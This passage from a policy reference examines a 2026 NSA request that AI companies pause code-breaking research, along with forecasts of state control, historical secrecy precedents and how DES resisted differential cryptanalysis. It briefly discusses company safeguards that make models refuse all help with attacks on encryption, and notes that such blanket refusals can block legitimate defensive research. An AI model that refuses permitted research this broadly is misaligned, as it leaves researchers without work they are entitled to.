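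Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. The legal basis is also unclear. Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA judge whether a model passes a threshold, but none of the ordinary secrecy laws clearly lets the agency demand clearances for privately funded mathematics. The Commerce Department could use export licences to restrict what foreign staff see, or the companies could agree to the rules by contract.

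An agreement seems more likely, because the companies have reportedly cooperated so far without an order and an agreement would spare the government a court case over prior restraint. In a statement on 5 December, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded the companies that they had promised to act responsibly in what he called "the historic White House Accord". The administration apparently expects such promises to have some influence on the companies.

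A clearance rule would affect foreign researchers most. US companies would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict key research to American staff. One of Reuters' sources warned that officials might classify work by some non-American cryptographers, who could then no longer read their own research.

The limits on customers would reach much further, and the companies have already started on them. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. A university researcher could therefore lose an important tool without receiving any order. In the 1980s an author could ignore the NSA's advice and publish, but a researcher whose model refuses to help has no official decision to challenge. (The researcher could switch to an open model, including a Chinese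 one, which officials would presumably like even less.)

These limits could also hinder defensive work, because cryptographers test a new method by trying to break it. A filter that blocks every attack on encryption would block some of the research needed to replace existing encryption. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that people developing new algorithms still need to look for attacks, and that those attacks can probably be applied to older algorithms.

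The proposals quickly met opposition. Geller (2026) reported on 7 December, in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, that large technology firms and independent experts thought research controls would hurt national security. Nobody had reported a final version of the rules by then.

### Who should decide

Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and would leave the decision to the government, expecting officials to set the rules. There is a good case for this, because a company cannot know which foreign agencies are close to the same discovery, or which military systems would fail if someone used it. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis.

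The NSA also breaks codes, which creates a conflict of interest. If it sees every finding first, it will sometimes learn of a flaw that it can use against other countries as long as nobody fixes it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses that the companies found, and he wants NIST, which sets civilian standards, to speak for the government instead.

In this case, though, the NSA warned the public, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies expected. That is some evidence against the suspicion that the agency wanted to keep the flaws for itself, but weaker evidence about what it would do with a flaw that only one company had found and nobody was discussing online.

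Goldwasser makes a distinction that the public argument often misses. She supports closer coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should be careful about disclosing flaws in systems that people use. What she opposes is slowing discovery itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical findings will stay within one country or a few laboratories. On this view the companies were right to withhold their findings, but the NSA was wrong to ask for a pause. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which her article discloses.)

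OpenAI's position is less clear. It cited Goldwasser's argument in the joint statement. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads this as pushback against restrictions on research. A day later, Altman praised the government for taking charge. Perhaps the company wants the research to continue but is willing to let officials decide.

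Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right in the long run. Britain's secret head start on public-key encryption lasted only a few years. But a delay of a few years, or even a few months, may be all that officials need.

Mowshowitz, who supports letting the government decide, replies that states have restricted this sort of mathematics for decades and can largely do so in practice. But he expects a halt at the three leading companies to produce a delay of only "between a few months and a year or two".

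According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A pause helps because it leaves fewer results to steal. But as Mowshowitz notes, a thief could also steal a frontier model's weights and use the model to do the research. The fear of theft is therefore at least as good a reason to guard the weights as to pause the research. The two companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

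### Two months of research against time to switch

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. Other estimates of the lead are longer. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor quoted by Mowshowitz, expects Chinese open models to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz himself guesses about twelve months, which would make the delay about a sixth of the lead.

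Even these fractions probably overstate the loss. The American companies paused one line of research but kept improving their models, so they could catch up quickly if they resumed. Chinese laboratories would also have to put serious effort into code-breaking to benefit from the pause.

A longer pause would do more harm because defenders would not know which methods were likely to fail next or whether the replacements were sound. If the companies had paused all research of this kind in June, for example, HAWK might still be a candidate standard, and the first people to find its flaw might have kept it secret.

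The benefit depends on how fast everyone else switches. A pause lasting until Anthropic and OpenAI finish their own switch, in the first half of 2027, could protect those two companies, but a pause of a year or two would end long before most organisations were ready. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order from June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gave agencies until 2035 to finish. NIST has since promised a faster timetable, but some devices have encryption built into their hardware and will need replacing.

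Delay can help protect messages that someone has already copied, which switching to new encryption cannot. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can. If nobody can break the old encryption for another two years, some of the secrets in those messages will no longer matter by then.

A short pause therefore seems defensible, because it gave officials time to understand the findings and warn people. The case for continuing the pause weakens each month, as foreign laboratories catch up and defenders learn nothing new. Letting a small team continue under NSA supervision, as the agency reportedly proposed, would partly avoid these problems, but it would give the NSA a lot of influence over who hears about the next weakness and when.

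## Published forecasts, models and a forecast from the precedents

Forecasters were predicting state control of AI research well before the NSA asked companies to stop looking for flaws in encryption. Most of them asked whether the government would take over a company or a project. Few considered the methods American officials have mostly used so far, which are requests, clearances and a first look at results.

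### Predictions of a government project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest prediction. He wrote in *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) He expected the leading laboratories to merge, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions on chips and power.

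Aschenbrenner argued from Covid and the atomic bomb that governments appear inactive until a threat is close, and then act very fast. In late February 2020 hardly any American official took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. In 1939 the government set up a uranium committee that gave Fermi $6,000 after months of waiting, and in December 1941 it launched a full-scale bomb project. He thought a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories might prompt governments to act on AI. He expected the result to resemble the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing more than literal nationalisation.

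Some of this has proved accurate. Models that were very good at finding software flaws alarmed officials in Washington in 2026, and companies have been cooperating "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). But the laboratories have not merged, and Congress has not appropriated the trillions he predicted. He also chose two emergencies in which the government eventually acted, so they cannot show how often officials are alarmed but do little.

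*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a close partnership by 2027 between the US government and the leading American developer, in which the government controls key decisions on training and deployment. This summary comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study by the think tank IAPS. So far there is good evidence only that the government influences deployment.

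In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis predicted a more gradual process, which it called soft nationalisation. It expected officials to use one policy lever after another as their security worries grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. This matches 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's merger does, but it was also much easier to get right because almost any intervention counts as a lever. The Cairo Review argues that by holding Mythos back, Anthropic conceded that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch, which helps anyone who wants the state to control releases.

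*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the government could get most of the effect of nationalisation without owning anything. Under the Defense Production Act it might claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. (The allocation power is little used, so this is a reading of the statute and not much more.)

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, rejects the claim that merging Western AGI development into one project is inevitable, and tentatively concludes that doing so would do more harm than good. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also restrain several competing projects. China might centralise in response and try harder to steal the model, so the net effect on the race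 with China is unclear. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend but would be a more attractive target. Forethought's main worry is that nobody outside the project would have comparable AI, or the expertise to expose abuses inside it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adds that if a state races for dominance, rivals could threaten to sabotage its project, and the threat might slow everyone down. Citing the paper, the IAPS study also warns that confident talk of an American project could prompt other countries to start their own. Some officials already talk this way. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

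### What surveys and markets expect

The IAPS study is the most careful attempt to estimate how likely a government takeover is. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy spent three hours online making estimates, reading one another's reasons and revising their answers. They considered the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by 2035. The study counted a project as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model.

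The organisers gave participants data on 35 past American technologies. The share that came from government-led projects was 23 per cent for past AI systems, 40 per cent for general-purpose technologies, 57 per cent for technologies with both helpful and harmful uses, 63 per cent for ambitious science and engineering, and 78 per cent for megaprojects. A statistical tool that weighted these groups equally gave a 59 per cent chance that the new system would come from a government-led project. The participants' average forecast was 34 per cent, and discussion changed almost nobody's mind. Some thought AI would move too fast for the government to launch a project in time, or that politicians would prefer private companies to do the work.

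Prediction sites cover narrower questions. Metaculus combines volunteers' forecasts into one. Its forecast for *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20 per cent. Another question there, *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), had only 18 forecasters. Octagon AI tracks a market on Kalshi, where people bet money on similar events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts from 19 May to 10 June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

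| Event | Probability | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US government-led project builds the first system that speeds up AI research tenfold | 34% (90% interval 11–61%) | 2025 | IAPS study |
| The US nationalises a company partway through building that system | 4% | 2025 | IAPS study |
| The US takes control of any American AI company or project before 2029 | 20% | October 2025 | Metaculus |
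| The US takes operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030 | 40% | Spring 2026 | Octagon AI |
| The US has a formal veto over frontier AI deployment before 2028 | 10% | June 2025 | Metaculus |
| The US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 | May–June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |

These numbers are more consistent than they seem. The Kalshi question runs a year longer than the Metaculus one, and bettors answered it after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Kalshi price also rose nine points on 18 April, the day after Anthropic's chief executive met White House officials, though that may be a coincidence. "Any company or project" is also a low bar, because control of one small project could satisfy it. *The Atlantic* asked former officials and other experts about full seizure, a much bigger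 step, and concluded that it was "in all likelihood not going to happen", according to Claw Times.

The outcome of the expert survey's forecast depends heavily on the question's wording. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but this did not count as a restriction on release because Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Some of the experts had argued that companies' voluntary restraint would make state action unnecessary. OpenAI soon provided an example of such restraint by staggering the launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

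War games show what players tend to do, though they don't give probabilities. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events in every game. The victims often learned of it only near the end, when they could no longer catch up. If real officials expect the same, they have a reason to control laboratories' security before anything else.

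### When publication helps attackers

A government that wants to restrict research needs some way to tell which results are dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose a test in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publication helps attackers if they could use the knowledge and would not have found it themselves. It helps defenders if they learn something new from it, a remedy exists, and they can put the remedy in place wherever it is needed.

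The attackers who gain most are therefore those of middling ability, who can apply the result but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". German physicists in 1940 were in this zone for the carbon measurement that Fermi withheld, since they could have used the correct value but their own measurement was wrong.

Publishing a software flaw usually favours the defender, because a company can write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. Knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon, so publishing centrifuge designs favours the attacker. Flaws in locks fall somewhere between. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier broken the Clipper chip, showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

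A flaw in widely used encryption is more like the flaw in the locks than like one in ordinary software, because the fix takes years to install. It is harder to judge whether attackers would find the flaw anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that another company with an equally good model could find them too.

For AI research in general, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expect publication to harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. Many AI attacks exploit social habits that can't be patched, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They also point out that a paper, its code and the model's weights help different people. A new idea mostly helps strong laboratories that hadn't thought of it, while weights mostly help people who can't afford to train a model. Licensing exports of weights would therefore do most to stop weaker actors,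 and secrecy about methods would do most to slow a rival state.

(Their framework leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so even a result that fails their test may be worth publishing.)

### A model of secrecy in a race

Secrecy also affects how recklessly rivals compete. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state starts with a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so the state's performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state 1 wins is

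e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is, from low values, where luck matters a great deal, to high values, where the state that is slightly ahead nearly always wins.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and both choose a safety level of 0.8, and that winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing. Each wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If one state cuts its safety to 0.6, it gains a lead of 0.2. When *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises only to 55 per cent and its expected payoff falls to 0.33. When *m* is 20, its chance of winning rises to 98 per cent and its expected payoff rises to 0.59, although the risk of disaster has doubled.

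Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which everyone's capability is public. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger in most races, so openness usually reduces the risk. In very decisive races the second effect is larger, and secrecy is safer.

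In this model, a state that took over a laboratory and classified its progress would usually make the race more dangerous. The result reverses if a lead of months could decide a military conflict, as Aschenbrenner and others who want a government project think it could. The model doesn't settle whether they are right. It also treats each state's capability as fixed, so it leaves out the main purpose of most secrecy, which is to stop a rival from learning how to do something. A government could perhaps make the race less dangerous and still protect its methods by announcing what its AI systems can do but not how they work.

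A newer model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), looks at companies that have agreed to slow down together. The longer a company can keep a new capability internal, the bigger the lead it can build before the others respond, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Long private reviews before release could therefore weaken an agreement on pace, unless the reviewers also check that companies are complying.

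### Ten episodes compared

The case histories are rougher evidence. The table leaves out 2026 because recent events are part of what a forecast has to explain.

| Episode | First response | End state | Time to liberalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1940 | Voluntary restraint | Absorption | 15 years for most reactor research |
| Gas centrifuges, 1960 | Suppression | Suppression | None after 66 years for the important details |
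| KMS laser fusion, 1969 | Suppression | Absorption | 24 years, in part |
| Encryption exports, 1977 | Suppression | Liberalisation | About 22 years |
| Davida's device, 1978 | Suppression | Liberalisation | 8 weeks |
| Nicolai's scrambler, 1978 | Suppression | Liberalisation | Nearly 6 months |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | Request, then suppression | Liberalisation | 6 months |
| Adleman's grant, 1980 | Attempted absorption | Civilian grant with a reporting condition | 4 months to the grant |
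| Merkle's paper, 1989 | Voluntary restraint | Leak | About a year or less |
| SILEX, 2001 | Suppression, with the owners' consent | Suppression | None after 25 years |

(The encryption rules were older than 1977, but Meyer's letter that year brought them to academics' attention.)

Five of the ten episodes ended within about a year and the other five lasted at least 15 years, so an average delay would be meaningless. The short episodes each concerned a single invention, article or grant, and in most of them someone protested, refused or already had a copy. The long ones each concerned a whole technology. Four were nuclear, and the fifth, encryption exports, ended only after internet commerce had made the rules expensive for much of American business.

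Absorption lasted in only two episodes, fission and laser fusion. Both needed equipment that private researchers struggled to pay for, while Adleman's mathematical work required no such equipment.

### How AI compares with the precedents

| Feature | Cryptography, 1975–2000 | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Almost none | Uranium, enrichment plants and reactors | Advanced chips and data centres |
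| Cost | A salary and a computer | A national budget | Very high to train, much lower to run |
| Capable actors | A few dozen researchers, later many companies | One state in 1945, nine with weapons now | A few companies, mainly American and Chinese |
| Foreign rivals | Real, but often with weak products | Strong within a few years | Months behind, on most estimates |
| Commercial demand | Low, then very high | Moderate, mainly for power | Very high |
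| Ease of copying | Trivial | Ideas easy, plants hard | Weights easy once stolen, training hard |

Frontier AI resembles nuclear technology in its cost and physical bottlenecks. A government that wanted to control it could start with a handful of companies and their data centres, whereas the NSA in 1980 had to persuade scattered professors. But as long as investors keep paying for those data centres, the state has little to offer the companies in return for control.

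Commercial demand makes AI look more like cryptography, and it should make broad restrictions unpopular. But AI companies can sell foreign customers access to models that run on domestic servers, so they may tolerate a rule on exporting weights much longer than Netscape tolerated the 40-bit limit on keys in exported software.

Neither nuclear secrecy nor cryptography has anything quite like releasing a general-purpose model to the public. Gibbons quotes two experts who make this point about nuclear weapons, and it is also true of encryption, which does one job. A released model can help millions of people do things its developer never tested. That is probably why officials have concentrated on release, and why most of the old legal tools, which deal with documents and inventions, fit models so badly.

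Rivals a few months behind shorten the useful life of any secret, as European centrifuges did in the 1960s, but they also frighten officials into keeping it. In the nuclear cases, fear usually had the stronger effect, and governments kept information secret for decades after foreigners had discovered much of it.

### Six forecasts for the end of 2028

The ranges below are this reference's own judgement. The events can happen together, so the numbers need not add up to 100.

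| Event by 31 December 2028 | What would count | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prepublication review | A US agency or leading AI company confirms a written rule or agreement under which the company submits research in a named subfield to the government before publishing it | 55–75% |
| Clearance requirement | An agency or leading company confirms that staff need a US security clearance for some AI research that the government does not fund | 30–50% |
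| Export licensing of weights | A published US rule requiring licences for some models' weights has taken effect; a letter to one company does not count | 30–50% |
| Secrecy order on a private AI result | A court, agency or recipient publicly confirms a John Doe order on an AI method | 2–6% |
| Majority state control | The US government holds most voting shares or board seats at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or has taken over its management by legal order | 2–6% |
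| Broad liberalisation | The government has publicly ended both pre-release review of frontier models and its limits on AI code-breaking research, without replacing either | 4–10% |

**Prepublication review** gets the highest range because companies are already close to it. Anthropic showed officials its lattice results before publishing them, and the NSA reportedly wants to see any significant code-breaking result first. In the 1980s the agency got a voluntary review system about two years after its director first asked for one in a speech. The administration also likes agreements. When the White House unveiled an industry accord in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The estimate stays below 75 per cent mainly because such an agreement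 could remain secret, as the release framework has. A published accord with a clause on research results would raise the estimate above 80 per cent. If the companies resumed code-breaking work and published it without consulting anyone, the estimate should fall below 40 per cent.

A **clearance requirement** has been under discussion since at least early December, but its legal basis is unclear, large technology firms oppose research controls, and the laboratories employ many foreigners who could not get clearances. A company could still agree to use a small cleared team for one kind of work without requiring clearances for other staff, and that would count for this forecast. The earliest sign might be a laboratory advertising jobs that require clearances but are unconnected with government contracts. The estimate would fall if the NSA settled for a first look.

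Both attempts at **export licensing of weights**, the 2025 rule and the Fable 5 directive, were quickly reversed. The next president takes office in January 2029, after the deadline, so any new rule would have to come from the administration that abandoned the 2025 one. It might write one, because a general rule is easier to defend than an emergency letter and China's draft controls would give it a precedent. China will probably finish its own list before 2029, but only an American rule counts for this forecast. A confirmed theft of a leading model's weights would raise the estimate to perhaps 70 per cent. Continued use of letters would lower it, because officials would have little need for a rule.

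The forecast for a **secrecy order** is low mostly because the public probably wouldn't learn of one. The patent office recorded 94 John Doe orders in the six years to 2025, which implies about 30 more by the end of 2028. If even one in twenty concerned AI, the chance of at least one such order would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or nearly 80 per cent. But the yearly counts don't list the orders' subjects, the orders forbid inventors to describe their work, and a company that wants government contracts is unlikely to tell the press. A breakdown of orders by technology, or another inventor publicising an order as Davida did, would change this forecast more than any new policy.

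These ranges differ most from the published ones on **majority state control**. The 40 per cent on Kalshi covers a longer period and any AI company or project, and the 34 per cent in the IAPS study includes ordinary contracts. The study's 4 per cent for nationalisation is closer to the event forecast here, though it is conditional on a particular breakthrough by 2035. An outright seizure would also probably need a new law.

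A financial rescue looks like a more plausible route than a seizure. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reported in June that Washington might buy stakes. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue for public ownership if private funding runs out. Senator Bernie Sanders has a separate plan for a one-time 50 per cent tax payable in AI companies' stock, according to Webull. His tax could bring public ownership of a company to about half, but it would have to pass Congress. A minority stake is much likelier and would not count. A collapse in a laboratory's funding, or a war with China, could multiply the estimate several times. A law forbidding the government to hold voting shares would reduce it to nearly zero.

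**Broad liberalisation** would need the government to give up two things at once within about two years. Single orders in the table often ended that quickly, but controls on a whole field never did. The best counterexample is the 2025 rule on weights, which lasted four months on paper. It ended because a new administration disliked its predecessor's policy, and no new administration arrives before the deadline. This estimate would rise if a court ruled against the framework, or if Chinese models overtook the American ones and made the limits pointless. It would fall almost to zero after a serious attack using an AI-discovered flaw.

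### Can ten cases support a forecast?

The ten cases in the table are hand-picked, so they give no base rate. They are there because somebody sued, complained to a newspaper or testified to Congress, and nobody knows how many similar cases never became public. Several are also connected. Davida and Nicolai, for example, received their orders from the same agency in the same spring, so their cases are hardly independent.

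Collecting more cases does not solve the problem. IAPS assembled 35 technologies, and the share of government-led projects still ranged from 23 to 78 per cent depending on which group one thought AI belonged to. A forecast from these cases therefore depends mostly on the choice of group, which cannot be determined from the data.

So the ranges above are not estimates from a sample of ten cases. The forecasts for review and clearances rest mainly on what the NSA and the companies have already done in 2026, and would hardly change without the table. The forecast for majority control rests more on law and money. The forecast for liberalisation depends most on the precedents, and a reader who distrusts them entirely might reasonably widen its range to between 3 and 20 per cent.

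The ten cases probably overrepresent disputes, which are more likely to be recorded than quiet compliance. *Scientific American* cut its hydrogen bomb article in 1950 without going to court, and other editors may have done the same without leaving any record. The full history therefore probably contains more voluntary restraint, and fewer reversals within six months, than the ten cases suggest. Correcting for this would raise the estimate for prepublication review and lower the one for liberalisation.

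By January 2029 anyone will be able to check whether each of the six events happened as defined, though six results are too few to show whether the ranges were well judged. A government majority stake in Anthropic would be strong evidence against a forecast of 2 to 6 per cent, but the absence of a clearance rule would be almost no evidence for or against a forecast of 30 to 50 per cent.

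## How secrecy affected safety research in the past

Governments that took control of nuclear technology and cryptography also took control of most research on making them safe. Some of that research got money and materials that no private laboratory could have had. But officials kept results from people who needed them, often without using the secrecy laws.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and reactor accidents

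From 1954 the AEC had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1957 it published a study of the worst accident it considered credible at a large reactor. Such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. *Time* magazine later said this scenario had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument.

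By 1964 companies were ordering much larger reactors, and the AEC asked its Brookhaven laboratory to update the study. The new worst case was 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. The AEC did not publish the update, and its chairman told Congress only that the consequences could be greater than the 1957 estimate. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, says the AEC feared more opposition to new reactors. The update came out in 1973, after the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics in Massachusetts, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

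The AEC had one respectable reason for withholding the study. Its figures could easily mislead people because they estimated how bad an accident could be but not how likely it was. But the commission did not start a full study of the probabilities until 1972. In the meantime, Congress renewed a law that capped liability for a reactor accident at $560 million, about a thirtieth of Brookhaven's damage estimate.

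John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin had a more personal dispute with the AEC. They worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, studying the health effects of radiation in a programme the AEC had asked Gofman to set up. In 1969 they calculated that if every American received the average dose federal guidelines allowed, about 16,000 more people would die of cancer each year. They later doubled this estimate and called for the limit to be cut at least tenfold.

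AEC officials replied, correctly, that nuclear plants released far too little radiation to cause anything like this, but the limit still legally allowed them to release more. Tamplin then lost most of his research staff, and Gofman lost the funding for his work on chromosomes, though he had a professorship at Berkeley to return to. Their managers denied punishing them. In 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the permitted exposure from power reactors about a hundredfold, and in 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that the dose in Gofman and Tamplin's calculation would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year. Gofman and Tamplin's higher figure was probably too high, but the question was worth the funding they lost.

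### The hearings on emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. In early 1971 engineers in Idaho tested such a system on an electrically heated, nine-inch model core. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it left through the simulated break without reaching the core.

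After the test, nobody could be confident that the real systems would work, though the model was too poor an imitation of a real reactor to prove that they would fail. The AEC issued interim rules, critics challenged them, and public hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists questioned witnesses for weeks. Some of the most damaging testimony came from engineers at the AEC's own laboratories, who said under questioning that they doubted the calculations behind the rules.

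In December 1973 the AEC tightened the requirements. Among other changes, it lowered the maximum allowed temperature of the metal around the fuel during an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. When the government finally tested emergency cooling on a small working reactor in 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. The critics had therefore been right that the evidence was thin, but the systems worked better than they had feared.

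They could take part only because the AEC had declassified most reactor technology in 1955 and the licensing rules let outsiders demand a hearing. Nobody held a hearing of this kind on the safety of nuclear weapons.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the weapons laboratories and energy research to a separate agency. Because the new regulator did not develop reactors, it could criticise them without embarrassing a programme of its own.

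### Leningrad and Chernobyl

The Soviet Union had no independent regulator with comparable power and no outside critics who could demand documents. Its RBMK reactors used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so when it boiled into steam, more neutrons were left to split uranium, and the faster reaction boiled more water. This effect was most dangerous at low power with most of the control rods withdrawn.

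On 30 November 1975, operators at the Leningrad plant were raising the power of an RBMK reactor after a shutdown when part of the core overheated. The overheating damaged fuel and released radioactive material. Investigators identified an instability in the reactor and recommended design changes, and the designers made some of them. But the authorities kept the accident secret, and its lessons did not reach the operators at Chernobyl, whose plant belonged to a different ministry.

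The control rods had another fault. Their lower sections were graphite, so a fully withdrawn rod pushed water out of the bottom of the core as it started to descend, which could briefly increase the power there. Engineers measured this effect at a Lithuanian RBMK in 1983, but nobody had corrected it at Chernobyl by 26 April 1986. That night the operators ran a test at low power with too few rods in the core. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

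The operators also broke rules, and Soviet officials at first blamed them for nearly everything. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and to the failure to pass on the lessons of earlier incidents. A rule setting a minimum number of control rods looks like a matter of efficiency to an operator who doesn't know that breaking it can make the shutdown button dangerous.

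A similar failure happened in the United States, so secrecy was not the only possible cause. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. Engineers at the company that built the reactor warned in internal memos that this could happen again. The warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, where another valve stuck open in March 1979, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. The United States had an independent regulator by then, and the information was not a state secret.

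Within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission was holding public hearings, and before the end of 1979 the industry had set up an institute to share lessons between plants. But the public did not know that the Leningrad accident had happened.

### The Data Encryption Standard

A government could protect people who used codes without telling them how. In the early 1970s the US standards bureau, later called NIST, wanted a cipher for unclassified data and asked the NSA to help judge the candidates. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reports that the NSA aimed to ensure that no attack on the chosen cipher was better than trying every key, and to make no unnecessary changes. IBM's entry became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

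By 1974, IBM's designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) knew of an attack that nobody had published, and they defended against it that year. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, explained the attack and the defence in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round combines part of the message with bits of the key using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result passes through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. An attacker who sees one message and its encrypted form soon loses track of the values in between, because unknown key bits enter every S-box.

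Differential cryptanalysis avoids this by using pairs of messages. Suppose that two inputs *a* and *b* are each combined with the same key bits *k*. The difference between the results is

(*a* XOR *k*) XOR (*b* XOR *k*) = *a* XOR *b*.

The key has cancelled out, so an attacker who chose the messages knows the difference entering the S-box without knowing the key. Some output differences are then much more likely than others. In one DES S-box, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100, and eight of them produce outputs that differ by 0010. If all 16 possible output differences were equally common, only two pairs would do so. The attacker guesses the most likely differences from round to round, encrypts a huge number of pairs, and looks for one whose final difference fits the guess, which can then be used to learn about the key.

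The IBM team could not make every output difference equally likely, so it limited how uneven they could be. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 pairs could share an output difference, which caps the attacker's chance at one in four for each S-box involved. The team also arranged the connections between S-boxes so that any pattern of differences would involve at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average, or about 26 over 16 rounds. If the S-boxes behave independently, which is only roughly true, the chance that a pair follows the whole pattern is at most one in a few thousand trillion.

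The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found the attack independently and published it in the early 1990s. Their best version skipped some of the rounds but still needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages, encrypted by a machine that held the secret key. This is fewer than the 2⁵⁶ possible keys, but making a target encrypt that many messages is much harder than testing keys on one's own computer. Their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, records that just before it went to press, Coppersmith told them IBM had known about the attack since 1974.

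IBM had kept the design criteria secret after talks with the NSA. According to Coppersmith, publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. The secrecy probably did help the NSA. DES users were protected from the technique without knowing it existed, but other designers were left with no defence against it. The Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, and researchers soon broke versions of it using differences of this kind.

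Silence also led many people to suspect, wrongly, that the NSA had changed the S-boxes to create a backdoor. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated, and its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported that the agency had not tampered with the design and had indirectly helped to develop the S-boxes. But neither the committee nor IBM could explain why the S-boxes were designed as they were, so sceptics had little reason to change their minds for more than a decade.

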